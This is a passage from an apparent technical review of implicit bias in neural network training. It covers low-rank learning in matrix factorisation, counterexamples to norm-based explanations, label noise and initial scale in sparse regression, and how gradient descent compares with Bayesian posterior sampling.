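The first direction is half learned at t ≈ 1.9, when the second has reached only about 0.04. The network is close to rank one at this point, although the loss does not favor low rank. A smaller start increases the separation. With a start of 10^-6, for example, the second direction is at about 0.0014 when the first is half learned.

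This exact solution assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, and that the initial weights are aligned with the target's singular directions so that these do not interfere with one another. In Saxe and colleagues' simulations, linear networks that started from small random weights followed nearly the same curves. A network with a tanh nonlinearity did too, though they expect that agreement to depend on the problem. *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow* (2025) removes the alignment assumption for symmetric factorisation. It proves that, from a general small start, the product stays close to the target's best rank-one approximation for a window of time, then to its best rank-two approximation in a later window, and so on.

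Following gradients isn't enough to produce this ordering. Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, derived the speed of each singular value σ for any smooth (more exactly, analytic) loss ℓ and any depth N:

dσ/dt = −N (σ²)^(1 − 1/N) ⟨∇ℓ(W), uvᵀ⟩

Here u and v are the singular vectors for σ. At depth two with the whole target observed, this reduces to the equation above. At depth one, where gradient descent adjusts W directly, the factor in front equals 1, so a singular value's current size no longer scales its growth rate. Both directions in the example would then be half learned at t ≈ 0.69. At greater depths, the factor slows the growth of small singular values more strongly, and the transition from slow to fast growth becomes sharper. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2019) derives similar dynamics for deep matrix sensing.

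### From full observation to a few measurements

If the learner observes the whole matrix, only one matrix fits, and the order of learning affects only how training reaches it. With few measurements, the order can decide which of the fitting matrices training reaches.

At depth one, the gradient is always a combination of the measurement matrices A_i, so gradient descent never changes W in the open directions. Starting near zero, it ends at the matrix with the smallest sum of squared entries among those that fit the measurements, and its prediction for every open direction is close to zero. Gradient descent here generalises no better than the wide sampler's average prediction.

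Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, analyse the early phase of training with two factors in the symmetric case, W = UUᵀ. While the weights are tiny, the downhill direction of the loss with respect to W is almost a fixed matrix Q, which for matrix sensing is the sum of the measurement matrices weighted by their results. The weights therefore approximately follow dU/dt = QU, a continuous form of power iteration, the textbook method for finding a matrix's leading eigenvector. With enough well-spread measurements, Q resembles W* up to scale, and its leading eigenvector points roughly along the strongest direction of the hidden matrix. Training amplifies that direction first, including its components outside the measured directions, so the factorisation fills in entries that gradient descent on W itself would leave unchanged.

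Li and colleagues then relate the whole run to a simple procedure, which they call greedy low-rank learning:

1. Restrict the answer to rank one and train until progress stops.
2. If the result minimises the loss among all allowed matrices, return it.
3. Otherwise, allow one more unit of rank, add a tiny new component in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and train again.

They show that gradient training with infinitesimal steps and infinitesimal initial weights is equivalent to this procedure under some assumptions, including that the best new direction is always unique. If the true rank is one and the first phase fits the measurements, training ends and the extra capacity goes unused. But a greedy search can overshoot the true rank, or stop at a low-rank matrix that fits the measurements but differs from W*. Ruling out these failures requires further conditions on the measurements.

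Alexander and colleagues take their guarantee for gradient descent from *Implicit Balancing and Regularization* (2023), which covers the two-factor case. Work in this area usually assumes the restricted isometry property, which means that the measurements approximately preserve the size of every low-rank matrix, so two different low-rank matrices cannot give nearly the same results. The guarantee also requires the initial weights to be small enough.

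The power-iteration picture explains why the weights have to start so small. Suppose the strongest direction in Q has strength μ_1, a spurious one has strength μ_2, and both start at size α in W. By the time the first has grown to order one, the second has reached about α^(1 − μ_2/μ_1). If the spurious direction is half as strong, starting at α = 10^-6 keeps it to about 0.001. If it is 90% as strong, the same start lets it reach 0.25, and keeping it to 0.001 would require α = 10^-30.

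### Rank and the nuclear norm

Researchers first described this preference in terms of the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. In *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) observed that gradient descent tended to find matrices that fit the measurements and had a low nuclear norm, even when the factorisation put no limit on rank. They conjectured that it finds the fitting matrix with the minimum nuclear norm in the limit where the step size and initial weights go to zero. Minimising the nuclear norm is a well-known way to recover low-rank matrices, so the conjecture would explain why the solutions generalise.

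Arora and colleagues used matrix factorisations to complete random 100 by 100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10, with initial weights of standard deviation 10^-3. When many entries were observed, factorisations of every depth approached the matrix with minimum nuclear norm, which was also the true one. When few were observed, they settled on matrices with a higher nuclear norm than the minimum-norm solution but a lower effective rank, a smooth measure of how many singular values matter. Depth-three factorisations showed this tendency more strongly than depth-two ones and reconstructed the matrices more accurately. Making the initial weights even smaller changed the results only at depth two, where it strengthened the tendency towards low rank.

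Li and colleagues later constructed a counterexample to the conjecture. In some completion problems, every norm grows without limit while the rank falls. The evidence therefore supports a preference for low rank more strongly than a preference for minimizing any particular norm.

### What the experiment and the proofs leave open

Alexander and colleagues compared the two methods on 5 by 5 matrices of rank one with 15 measurements, using eight random seeds. As the factorisation widened, guess-and-check's error in the open directions rose towards that of an untrained draw, while gradient descent continued to generalise. Adding factors improved guess-and-check. The experiment confirms the direction of both effects on a problem small enough for actual guessing, but eight seeds at this size provide little evidence about the rates.

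The width theorem holds the training tolerance fixed while the width grows, and the constant in O(1/√k) can depend on that tolerance. The probability of generalising given a fit is the joint probability of fitting and generalising, divided by the probability of fitting. An error of order 1/√k in the joint probability is therefore negligible only if the probability of fitting is much larger than 1/√k. With 15 measurements, the probability of fitting falls very quickly as the tolerance tightens. At an ordinary width, the theorem may therefore give no useful bound for nearly exact fits, although the true error could be much smaller than the bound.

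The theorem also assumes an anti-symmetric activation, meaning σ(−x) = −σ(x). The identity and tanh qualify, but ReLU does not. ReLU outputs are never negative, so in a wide two-factor model with Gaussian weights, two entries in the same row of W have a correlation of 1/π, about 0.32, which extra width does not remove. Measuring one entry therefore gives some information about the others in its row. It gives much less information than knowing the rank would, but measured and open directions are no longer cleanly separated. This may partly explain why Pakman and colleagues did not see a similar decline with width on images, though their networks also differed in many other ways.

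The two methods also start from different distributions. The selection ratio assumes that training starts from the sampler's prior, but the guarantee for gradient descent requires far smaller initial weights than that prior normally produces. So even if gradient descent almost always ended in the small region around W*, we could not divide its frequency by the sampler's 1 in 10^11 and conclude that the selection ratio is about 10^11.

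In the wide limit, gradient descent would no longer differ from the sampler if it started from the sampler's usual weights. Lee and colleagues' result on proportional kernels implies that training a very wide network without activation functions, starting at the standard scale, draws from the posterior. The directions that the measurements leave open keep their random initial values, the selection ratio is 1, and neither method recovers the matrix. Sparse regression shows a similar dependence on initial scale.

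If the sampler is given the tiny weights instead, the result depends on which limit is taken first. If the width goes to infinity at a fixed prior variance, the sampler fails for the reason already given, however small that variance is. If the width stays fixed and the variance shrinks towards zero, the posterior over exact fits is again a cold posterior, and it concentrates on the settings with the smallest sum of squared weights. For a two-factor product, the smallest sum of squares that produces a given W is twice its nuclear norm. The sampler would therefore end near the fitting matrix with minimum nuclear norm, which is W* if there are enough measurements. Finding a fit by blind guessing would take even longer than before, but the posterior would generalise.

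Even then, the two methods may disagree. Arora and colleagues found that, when measurements were scarce, gradient descent reached solutions with a lower effective rank but a higher nuclear norm than the minimum-nuclear-norm solution, which the cold sampler would find. At matched small scales, the methods would therefore differ only on problems with too little data for nuclear-norm minimisation to succeed. The gap in the width theorem is much larger because the theorem compares training from a small initialisation with a sampler that draws ordinary weights.

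## Matrix completion and single neurons: biases that no norm describes

Gunasekar and colleagues' conjecture about the nuclear norm was one case of what many researchers hoped, that training a neural network would find the solution that minimises some norm, perhaps a different one for each architecture and optimiser. This happens in linear regression with more weights than examples, where gradient descent from zero finds the weights with the smallest sum of squares among all those that fit the data. If neural networks behaved in the same way, one could predict the outcome of training by solving a minimisation problem, without following the path of training.

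### Norms, penalties and priors

A norm is the narrowest of three ways to describe such a bias. Doubling a matrix doubles its norm, and the norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms. If any entry of a matrix grows without limit, so does its every norm.

A penalty is any function R of the weights such that, among the weights that fit the data, training ends at those where R is smallest. Rank can serve as a penalty but is not a norm, because doubling a matrix leaves its rank unchanged.

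Evidence against a norm is not necessarily evidence against a prior, because a prior conditioned on the data spreads probability over the fitting functions instead of singling one out. A penalty R corresponds to a prior with density proportional to exp(−R), if the total mass is finite. Minimising R among the fits finds the point where the posterior is densest, but a typical draw can lie far from that point if less dense regions have much more volume. With Gaussian weights, for example, the density depends only on the sum of squared weights, yet products of many Gaussian matrices are nearly rank one.

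### A missing entry that grows without bound

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, tested whether a norm can describe gradient descent's implicit bias, using a 2 by 2 matrix with observed entries W_12 = 1, W_21 = 1 and W_22 = 0. W_11 is unobserved, so any value of it fits the data exactly. The table shows how the fitting matrices change as W_11 grows.

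| W_11 | Singular values | Nuclear norm | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 10.10 and 0.099 | 10.20 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 100.01 and 0.010 | 100.02 | 1.001 |

Minimising the nuclear norm would set W_11 to zero, and minimising any other norm would keep it within a bounded range. Lowering the effective rank instead requires W_11 to grow. No matrix that fits the data has rank one, but fitting matrices come arbitrarily close to rank one as W_11 goes to infinity.

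Which way training goes depends on the sign of the determinant, W_11 W_22 − W_12 W_21. When the learner represents W as a product of N factors, the equation of Arora and colleagues makes a small singular value σ change at a rate proportional to σ^(2 − 2/N). With two or more factors, this rate falls at least as fast as σ itself, so σ can shrink exponentially but never reaches zero. The size of the determinant is the product of the singular values, so the determinant never reaches zero either and cannot change sign. If it starts positive, then throughout training

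W_11 W_22 > W_12 W_21

As training fits the off-diagonal entries, the right-hand side approaches 1. When W_22 is 0.01, W_11 must then exceed about 100, and when W_22 is 0.0001, about 10,000. Every exact fit has determinant −1, so training can approach zero loss only if W_11 and every norm of the matrix go to infinity. Razin and Cohen prove that when the loss ℓ is half the sum of squared errors, any norm of the matrix is at least a/√ℓ − b, where a and b depend on the norm. Meanwhile, the matrix lies within 3√2·√ℓ of the set of matrices with rank at most one.

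The theorem assumes gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitesimal steps) on a product of at least two factors whose inner dimensions do not limit the product's rank. The initial factors must be balanced, meaning W_(l+1)ᵀ W_(l+1) = W_l W_lᵀ for each neighbouring pair, and their product must have a positive determinant. Under common random initialisations the determinant is positive half the time, and shrinking the weights does not change its sign.

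The theorem bounds the norms in terms of the loss but does not guarantee that the loss reaches zero. Razin and Cohen prove convergence only for two factors whose initial product is the identity scaled by a number between 0 and 1. For other cases they rely on experiments, in which W_11 grew as the loss fell under both balanced and ordinary random initialization. All runs first followed the same curve, then left it and entered a phase of weaker growth. The effect was stronger with smaller step sizes and initializations, and with three or more factors.

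A norm can fail to predict the completion even when no entry diverges. If the observed value of W_22 is 0.01 instead of 0, the completion with the smallest nuclear norm has W_11 = 0.01, but a run that keeps its determinant positive and fits the data must end with W_11 at 100 or more. At exactly 100 the matrix has rank one, so if the hidden matrix had rank one, a learner biased towards low rank would be right and nuclear-norm minimisation would be badly wrong.

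### Rank, volume and the pattern of observations

Razin and Cohen suggest that rank minimisation describes the bias better. In their experiments, gradient descent from small weights also tended to find low-rank tensors (arrays with more than two indices). The tensor factorisation they trained is equivalent to a kind of nonlinear convolutional network. In later experiments, Hou, Sra and Yurtsever found that the tendency towards low rank persists even when the factors grow without bound, a case that existing theories often exclude (*Implicit Bias in Matrix Factorization and its Explicit Realization*, 2025). *Compressive Sensing* (2026) still presents low-rank bias in matrix recovery as an expectation, supported by experiments on 20 by 20 matrices of rank two.

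Rank alone does not always predict which solution training finds. *Deep Linear Networks for Matrix Completion* (Cohen, Menon and Veraszto, 2022) simulated completion problems with only a few rank-deficient solutions, and training from small weights reached only some of them. These had the lowest rank and, among solutions of that rank, the largest volume around them. In another example all the solutions had the same rank, and the outcomes still clustered where the volume was greatest. The volume density goes to infinity as a singular value goes to zero, so a preference for large volume also explains the preference for low rank.

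This resembles the volume hypothesis but uses a different volume. Cohen and colleagues derive their volume from the geometry of balanced weights. Exactly balanced settings have zero volume among all weight settings, so a random draw would almost surely miss them. The simulations therefore support a volume-based account of gradient descent, but they don't show that gradient descent samples from the posterior.

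*Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion* (2024) reports that the bias also depends on how the observed entries are connected. A description of the bias by rank or by a norm may therefore be incomplete if it ignores which entries are observed.

### A single ReLU neuron

The matrix example does not rule out a penalty that is not a norm. In *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, Vardi and Shamir (2020) rule out every non-trivial penalty for one ReLU neuron, which computes max(0, w·x). Their three training inputs are (3, −1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (0, γ, γ), with labels 16, 18 and 0. For any positive γ, the neuron fits all three exactly when w = (5, −1, s) with s at most 1. The solution with the smallest L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights) has s = 0.

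Gradient flow from w = 0 does not reach it. Vardi and Shamir set the ReLU's slope at zero to a positive value, because training would otherwise never start. The first two examples initially push the second weight up. This makes the output on the third input positive, although its label is 0, and the resulting error pushes the third weight below zero. The second weight later falls towards −1 and the neuron switches off on the third input. After that, the third weight stays fixed at its negative value. The final s lies between −0.045 and −0.035 for γ = 1, between −0.12 and −0.10 for γ = 2, and between −0.22 and −0.20 for γ = 5.

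Suppose that some penalty R(w) predicted the endpoint on every dataset. The points (5, −1, s) with s at most 0 fit the data for all these values of γ, so each endpoint must have the lowest R among these points, and R must therefore be equal at all the endpoints. Rotating the inputs rotates the training path, and scaling the labels scales it, so similar equalities hold in every direction and at every size. Vardi and Shamir combine these equalities to prove that R has the same value at every non-zero w, which means it cannot favour one non-zero solution over another.

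The proof shows that no single function of the weights describes the bias exactly for all datasets, but one could still describe it approximately. In this example the L2 norm is an excellent approximation, since even at γ = 5 the endpoint's norm is less than 0.1% above the smallest norm of any solution. In general, Vardi and Shamir prove that if gradient flow from zero fits the data, the norm of its endpoint is at most twice the smallest norm of any fit. For strictly increasing activations, such as a ReLU with a small positive slope for negative inputs, a run that fits the data ends exactly at the fit closest to its start.

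They also studied a network with one hidden neuron, v·max(0, w·x). Training from weights near zero keeps the size of v close to the length of w. They proved that this balance is the only bias a penalty can express, under an assumption about the limit of training that they support with simulations.

A penalty that depends on the data could still describe gradient flow's bias exactly, but Vardi and Shamir point out that this can be done trivially, by assigning 0 to whatever gradient flow returns and 1 to everything else. A data-dependent penalty explains the bias only if it is simpler than the training run it describes.

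Vardi and Shamir chose their inputs by hand. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, analysed random inputs in very high dimensions, with one or two neurons and finite steps. For n examples with d independent features of unit variance, they prove that gradient descent ends at a distance of order √(n/d) from the minimum-norm solution. They assume that d is at least of order n² and that training starts from small weights at which every example activates the neurons. For a single neuron, the gap disappears if all the labels are positive.

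The two solutions may not be close relative to their size, although Lai and colleagues describe them as very close. Inputs like these are nearly perpendicular to one another, so with labels of fixed size, the minimum-norm solution itself has length of order √(n/d). By this estimate, the gap does not shrink relative to the solution as the dimension grows.

Other recent work uses penalties that are approximate, or exact only under special conditions. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) treats trained weights as if they minimised the training loss plus an unknown penalty, and estimates that penalty from the weights. *Implicit regularization of normalized gradient descent* (2026) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a function to be an implicit regulariser for a variant of gradient descent that ignores the gradient's length.

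### Convex problems with no common regulariser

Similar failures occur without the complicated loss surfaces of neural networks. In *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?*, Dauber, Feder and colleagues (2020) found them in stochastic convex optimisation, where each example contributes a convex loss, so no local minimum is worse than the global one. With suitable step sizes, SGD provably generalises in this setting, although some solutions that minimise the training loss do not. A regulariser that steered SGD towards the solutions that generalise would be a natural explanation.

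Their basic construction has two weights. The loss is half the squared distance to the half-line of points (a, 1) with a ≥ 0, where a displacement (u_1, u_2) has squared length u_1² + u_1u_2 + u_2². Starting from (0, 0), gradient descent first moves up and to the right, because the closest point of the half-line is its end at (0, 1) and the skewed distance tilts the gradient. Once the closest point moves into the interior of the half-line, the path goes straight up and, with infinitesimal steps, ends at about (0.19, 1). Under ordinary distance, gradient descent goes straight to (0, 1).

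Both endpoints minimise both losses, so a regulariser that explained both runs would have to take the same value at each. A strongly convex regulariser, one that curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount, would then be lower at some point between them that also minimises the loss, so it cannot explain both runs. Dauber and colleagues adjust the construction to extend the result to every regulariser that is not constant away from zero, apart from some pathological ones. For each regulariser covered, there is a problem on which another solution has a lower regulariser value than the one SGD reaches, and a training loss at least as low.

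A regulariser chosen separately for each data distribution is harder to rule out. When there are at least about as many weights as examples, Dauber and colleagues construct a distribution on which every strongly convex regulariser fails with probability about one in ten. They prove a weaker result for arbitrary regularisers. On some problem, many solutions match or beat SGD's on both training loss and penalty. There are so many that an arbitrary choice from a set of the same size could overfit on another convex problem, so the penalty alone cannot explain why SGD generalises. They accept that some implicit bias always exists, and they leave open whether similar limits hold for strongly convex regularisers when examples far outnumber weights. These are worst-case constructions, so they do not show how often regularisers fail on ordinary data.

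### What carries over to posterior sampling

For matrices, a prior can reproduce the divergence that minimising any norm would rule out. Suppose guess-and-check samples factorisations of width one and accepts a draw when each observed entry is within 0.01 of its target. Since W_11 W_22 = W_12 W_21 at this width, the absolute value of W_11 in every accepted draw is at least 0.99²/0.01, or about 98. Tightening the tolerance raises this minimum without limit. The failure of norms in Razin and Cohen's example is therefore not an argument against a Bayesian description.

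The full-width network has a different prior, and gradient descent and Bayesian sampling do seem to disagree there. With two factors and very small Gaussian weights, the posterior over exact fits concentrates near the smallest nuclear norm, at W_11 = 0. Gradient flow from a balanced start with a positive determinant sends W_11 to infinity. But independent Gaussian weights are only approximately balanced, and Razin and Cohen's experimental runs eventually left the diverging curve. It is therefore unclear how often and how far training would depart from the posterior if the prior were the same distribution used to initialize training.

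The single neuron gives a sharper result, because a posterior over exact fits depends only on which weights fit the data. The same weights fit the datasets for γ = 1, 2 and 5, so any fixed prior gives the same posterior for all three. Gradient flow from zero ends at a different point for each dataset, so no fixed prior can match all three outcomes exactly. The endpoints differ because the gradients depend on the size and direction of the errors made before the neuron fits the data, which guess-and-check does not use.

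However, the Bayesian picture that Mingard and colleagues defend is approximate and concerns only the labels that networks assign to a finite test set. A difference of 0.2 in one weight of a vector of length 5.1 would rarely change those labels. The paths of training would challenge their claim only if they led to functions that differ on many test inputs.

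## Sparse regression: how initial scale and gradient noise choose the solution

No fixed penalty predicts where a single ReLU neuron ends on every dataset. For a linear model with squared weights there is one, and it depends on how large the weights are at the start. The usual test problem is sparse regression, which means fitting a linear function when there are fewer examples than coefficients and only a few of the true coefficients differ from zero. The model writes each coefficient as a difference of squares:

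b_i = u_i² − v_i²

It can express the same functions as ordinary linear regression, so any difference in outcome comes from training u and v instead of b.

### An exact penalty at every starting scale

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, start every u_i and v_i at the same value α, so that all coefficients begin at zero, and follow the gradient of the squared error with infinitesimal steps. They prove that if training fits the data, it ends at the fit that minimises

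Q_α(b) = α² Σ q(b_i/α²), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2)

Near zero, q(z) is about z²/4, and for large z it grows like |z| log|z|. As α goes to infinity, training therefore approaches the L2 solution, which has the smallest sum of squared coefficients. As α goes to zero, it approaches the L1 solution, which has the smallest sum of absolute values and is usually sparse.

If the only training example has inputs 2 and 1 and label 2, every fit satisfies 2b_1 + b_2 = 2. The L2 solution is (0.8, 0.4) and the L1 solution is (1, 0). Minimising Q_α gives the endpoints between them.

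| Starting weight α | b_1 | b_2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.800 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.803 | 0.394 |
| 0.1 | 0.952 | 0.097 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.010 |

The transition comes from the same compound growth that makes small initial weights favour low-rank matrices. Each weight's growth rate is proportional to its input and to the current error. If τ measures the accumulated error, the coefficients are b_1 = 2α² sinh(2τ) and b_2 = 2α² sinh(τ). With a large α, the model fits the label after very little growth, while sinh is still nearly linear and b_1 is about twice b_2. With a small α, the weights must grow by a large factor, and b_1 accounts for almost the whole label before b_2 becomes noticeable.

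As with matrices, the initial scale must be much smaller when the inputs are close in size. If the second input were 1.8 instead of 1, getting b_2 below 0.01 would take α = 10^-10. Woodworth and colleagues prove that a moderately large α is enough to approximate the L2 solution. They also prove that α must be exponentially small in 1/ε for Q_α to be proportional to the L1 norm within a relative error ε for all coefficient vectors at once. In deeper models, which use differences of cubes or higher powers, a polynomially small α is enough.

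The choice of solution determines whether the model generalises. With Gaussian inputs and r non-zero coefficients out of d, the L1 solution needs on the order of r log d examples to generalise, and the L2 solution needs on the order of d.

*On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) adds that the balance between the two layers' starting weights matters as well as their scale. Imbalance pushes training back towards the lazy regime, and balanced starts gave the best results in the paper's sparse-regression test.

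A Bayesian sampler would give the same solution as gradient descent at one end of this range. If all the weights have Gaussian priors with variance σ², the posterior over exact fits concentrates on the L1 solution as σ shrinks, just as it concentrates on the minimum nuclear norm solution in matrix factorisation. With a large σ, the posterior spreads over fits with coefficients of order σ² instead of concentrating on the L2 solution. This difference from gradient descent arises partly from starting with u = v, because lazy training from large random weights would also leave random values in the unconstrained directions.

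### Noise that multiplies the weights

Starting weights of 10^-10 are impractical, because the weights then take a long time to leave the neighbourhood of zero. HaoChen, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Shape Matters*, showed that noise can replace the small start. They use the simpler model b_k = v_k² and train it by SGD, adding a random s = ±δ to the label at every step. With step size η, the update is

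v_k ← v_k · [1 − η x_k (prediction − label − s)]

The noise reaches v_k multiplied by v_k itself, so large weights fluctuate a lot and small ones hardly at all.

Suppose there is no gradient, and a single weight v starts at 1 and randomly rises or falls by 10% at each step. One step up and one step down multiply it by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so after 500 of each it has fallen to about 0.007. The average over many runs stays at 1 because a few runs grow very large, but a typical run goes to zero. HaoChen and colleagues prove this by following √v, whose expected value falls at every step because the square root is concave. Noise of constant size doesn't pull the weight toward zero, and the weight's variance grows without limit.

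The noise also has to scale separately for each weight. If every weight received noise in proportion to the length of the whole vector, the small weights would get too much to settle at zero.

Ordinary mini-batch noise depends on the weights in a similar way, but it disappears once the model fits every example exactly, because each example's gradient is then zero. Label noise persists, which makes it easier to analyse.

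### What the recovery theorem assumes

The theorem covers standard Gaussian inputs and a true v whose entries are all 0 or 1, with r ones among d entries. The number of examples n can be far below d but must be at least of order r², up to logarithmic factors. All weights start at the same value τ, which can be large. The noise level δ must be at least of order τ²d², again up to logarithmic factors. Training then goes through three stages:

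1. With a step size of order 1/δ, the noise outweighs the gradient and shrinks every weight to at most 1/d.
2. With a step size of order 1/δ², the gradient outweighs the noise on the true non-zero entries, which grow to within 0.1 of their targets. On the others the noise still wins, and they keep shrinking.
3. With a smaller step size still, all entries converge to within the chosen error of the truth.

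This succeeds with probability at least 0.9. Gradient descent from the same large start would instead end near the closest fit, which generalises poorly.

The assumption about the inputs matters. In the one-example problem 2b_1 + b_2 = 2, label noise also produces a sparse solution, but it is (0, 2) rather than (1, 0). Let a be the step size times the noisy error. Each step multiplies v_1 by 1 − 2a and v_2 by 1 − a, and so the ratio v_1/v_2² by (1 − 2a)/(1 − a)². For small steps this factor is below 1 whenever a is not zero. While the noise lasts, v_1 therefore shrinks relative to v_2² until b_2 accounts for the whole label. In effect, the noise penalises each coefficient in proportion to its squared input. Gaussian inputs have the same mean square in every coordinate, so under the theorem's conditions this penalty is close to the L1 norm.

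### Equal noise in all directions

Langevin dynamics adds Gaussian noise ξ of equal strength in every direction:

v ← v − η∇L(v) + √(2η/β) ξ

With small steps and enough time, Langevin dynamics normally visits each region in proportion to the integral of exp(−βL) over that region. If βL is the negative log-likelihood plus the negative log-prior, the points it visits are samples from the posterior. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) needs less computation per step because it computes the gradient from batches.

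In the one-example problem, the exact fits form the ellipse 2v_1² + v_2² = 2. As the noise becomes weak, Langevin dynamics without a prior spreads along this ellipse, with b_1 = cos²θ and b_2 = 2 sin²θ for a uniformly distributed angle θ. It passes near both sparse solutions but doesn't settle at either, and b_1 is above 0.95 only about 14% of the time.

It can fail more severely in high dimensions. HaoChen and colleagues prove that when the true coefficients are all zero and n is at most d/3, the integral of exp(−βL) over all weights is infinite for every β, with probability at least 0.9. With so few examples, there is usually a direction in which all the coefficients can grow together without changing any prediction. The exact fits extend to infinity along this direction and their total volume is infinite, so the dynamics have no stationary distribution.

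But the theorem leaves out the prior. A Gaussian prior on the weights multiplies the density by exp(−Σv_k²/2σ²), which equals exp(−Σb_k/2σ²). Since the coefficients cannot be negative here, this is an L1 penalty, and it makes the integral finite. A small σ again favours the L1 solution. HaoChen and colleagues' result is therefore evidence against Gaussian noise as a substitute for SGD noise, but not against Bayesian sampling with a suitable prior.

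### The experiments on regression and photographs

HaoChen and colleagues tested a model with 100 weights, 40 examples and 5 non-zero targets, starting every weight at 1. Label noise and simulated mini-batch noise led to much better solutions than full-batch gradient descent or Gaussian noise of the best strength they tried. The Gaussian runs had four times as many steps but eventually diverged. The step size decreased over time only in the label-noise runs, which complicates the comparison. The noise was also far weaker than in the theorem (δ = 1, while τ²d² = 10,000), so the method seems to need much less noise in practice than the theorem requires.

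They also trained VGG19, a 19-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Raising the batch size from 26 to 256 reduced accuracy. Adding label noise recovered the lost accuracy, about 15 points, while tuned Gaussian noise gained only about 2. The label noise in this test combined randomly changed labels with Gaussian noise on the gradient at the network's output. This Gaussian noise reaches each weight through the rest of the network, so it still depends on the weights.

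According to the analysis in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2021), label noise acts like a smaller starting scale α. On a problem of the same dimensions, adding noise only during the first 1,000 steps gave sparser solutions, but too much noise slowed training or prevented it from converging.

### SGD as diffusion through a porous medium

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, reach a conclusion much closer to the Bayesian view. They model the late phase of SGD as diffusion through a porous material, in which the regions of low loss are the pores. The geometry enters through the local learning coefficient λ. Near a given solution, the volume of weights with loss within ε of that solution's shrinks roughly as ε^λ, so a lower λ means more room. A further number, the spectral dimension d_s, describes how quickly SGD spreads through that room. Together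 they determine a diffusion strength

D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s)

where ξ is the length scale over which the model averages. In a region where D is roughly constant, the steady distribution of the weights is proportional to exp(−L/D), after setting a friction constant to 1. For m training examples and log-loss, this is the likelihood raised to the power 1/(mD). SGD would thus sample from a tempered posterior whose temperature varies with how accessible each region is.

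The derivation assumes large batches, a small learning rate, a bounded weight space, a steady state, and noise that is equally strong in every direction. Hennick and De Baerdemacker justify the last assumption with a lemma that the noise matrix comes arbitrarily close to a multiple of the identity as the learning rate falls or the batch grows. But the matrix gets closer only in absolute terms, because the noise itself vanishes. The lemma does not show that the noise becomes more equal across directions relative to its size, which is what separates label noise from Langevin noise. Hennick and De Baerdemacker leave steady flows driven by label noise for future work.

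They tested the diffusion model by tracking how far weights move. In three small language models and three image networks, the distance closely followed a power law in time (r² ≥ 0.98) and grew no faster than the square root of time, the rate of ordinary diffusion. The predicted bound, d_s ≤ λ, also held, but this is not an independent check. They computed d_s as 2λ times the fitted exponent, so the bound holds whenever the exponent is at most one half. With Adam, which the theory does not cover, one language model exceeded the bound (d_s = 36.6, λ = 32.05).

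Their direct test of the posterior used 512 points in two interlocking crescents and a network with two hidden layers of 64 ReLU units. They trained it with SGD from 500 random starts, approximated the posterior with SGLD, grouped the solutions into clusters and compared each cluster's share under the two methods. SGD favoured a different cluster from the posterior. After the correction for accessibility (ξ = 0.5), the two distributions nearly matched, with a KL divergence of 0.009.

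This agreement is weaker evidence than the figure suggests. Hennick and De Baerdemacker chose ξ by checking how well different values matched the distribution of SGD solutions, and they started SGLD from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and lowest λ. A sampler started there is unlikely to find a region that SGD never reaches. The uncorrected shares differed between clusters, so the selection ratio was not 1 even among regions that both methods visited.

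### When small steps favour singular points

Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, asks where Langevin dynamics goes after it has fitted the data. He lets the learning rate go to zero and follows the motion along the zero set, the weights at which the training loss is exactly zero. Points with a lower local learning coefficient are "more singular". (Where coefficients tie, a logarithmic correction to the volume decides.)

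His introductory example has two weights, and in one case the loss amounts to x⁴y². Its zero set is the two axes. Away from the origin, λ is 1/2 on the horizontal axis, where the loss rises as y², and 1/4 on the vertical axis, where it rises as x⁴. Suppose the dynamics start on the horizontal axis. The valley of low loss around it has a width proportional to 1/x², so it widens towards the origin, and random sideways motion produces an average drift of −2/x along the axis. The drift strengthens as x shrinks, and the process reaches the vertical axis and never leaves it. With equal exponents, it would stop at the origin.

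For general analytic losses, Larsson derives a candidate for the limiting motion. It passes through progressively more singular parts of the zero set and ends in the most singular part it can reach without leaving that set. Bayesian posteriors also concentrate on the most singular solutions as data accumulate, so this is a reason to expect local search to end in similar places. He has not proved that the dynamics converge to this limit. The analysis excludes ReLU networks, which are not analytic, and noise whose covariance equals the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Label noise has this covariance, up to a constant, once the model fits the data.

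The pull towards singular points does not help Langevin dynamics find the true solution in HaoChen and colleagues' negative example either. Near that solution, v = 0, the loss typically rises with the fourth power of distance in d directions, which gives a volume exponent of d/4. Around other exact fits, it rises with the square of distance in n directions, which gives n/2. When d is more than twice n, n/2 is the smaller exponent, so the true solution is no more singular than its neighbours and equal noise does not favour it. Weight decay would change this, because Larsson's limit then includes a drift towards smaller weights.

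### Run length, noise shape and reachable regions

The effects of noise build up slowly. In HaoChen and colleagues' regression experiment, label noise lowers the logarithm of a weight by about η²δ²/2 per step, so the weight takes about 20,000 steps to shrink by a factor of e, even if no gradient opposes the change. Training can fit the data much sooner. Mingard and colleagues stopped most runs too early for this effect to build up, so their results are little evidence for or against either account of late training.

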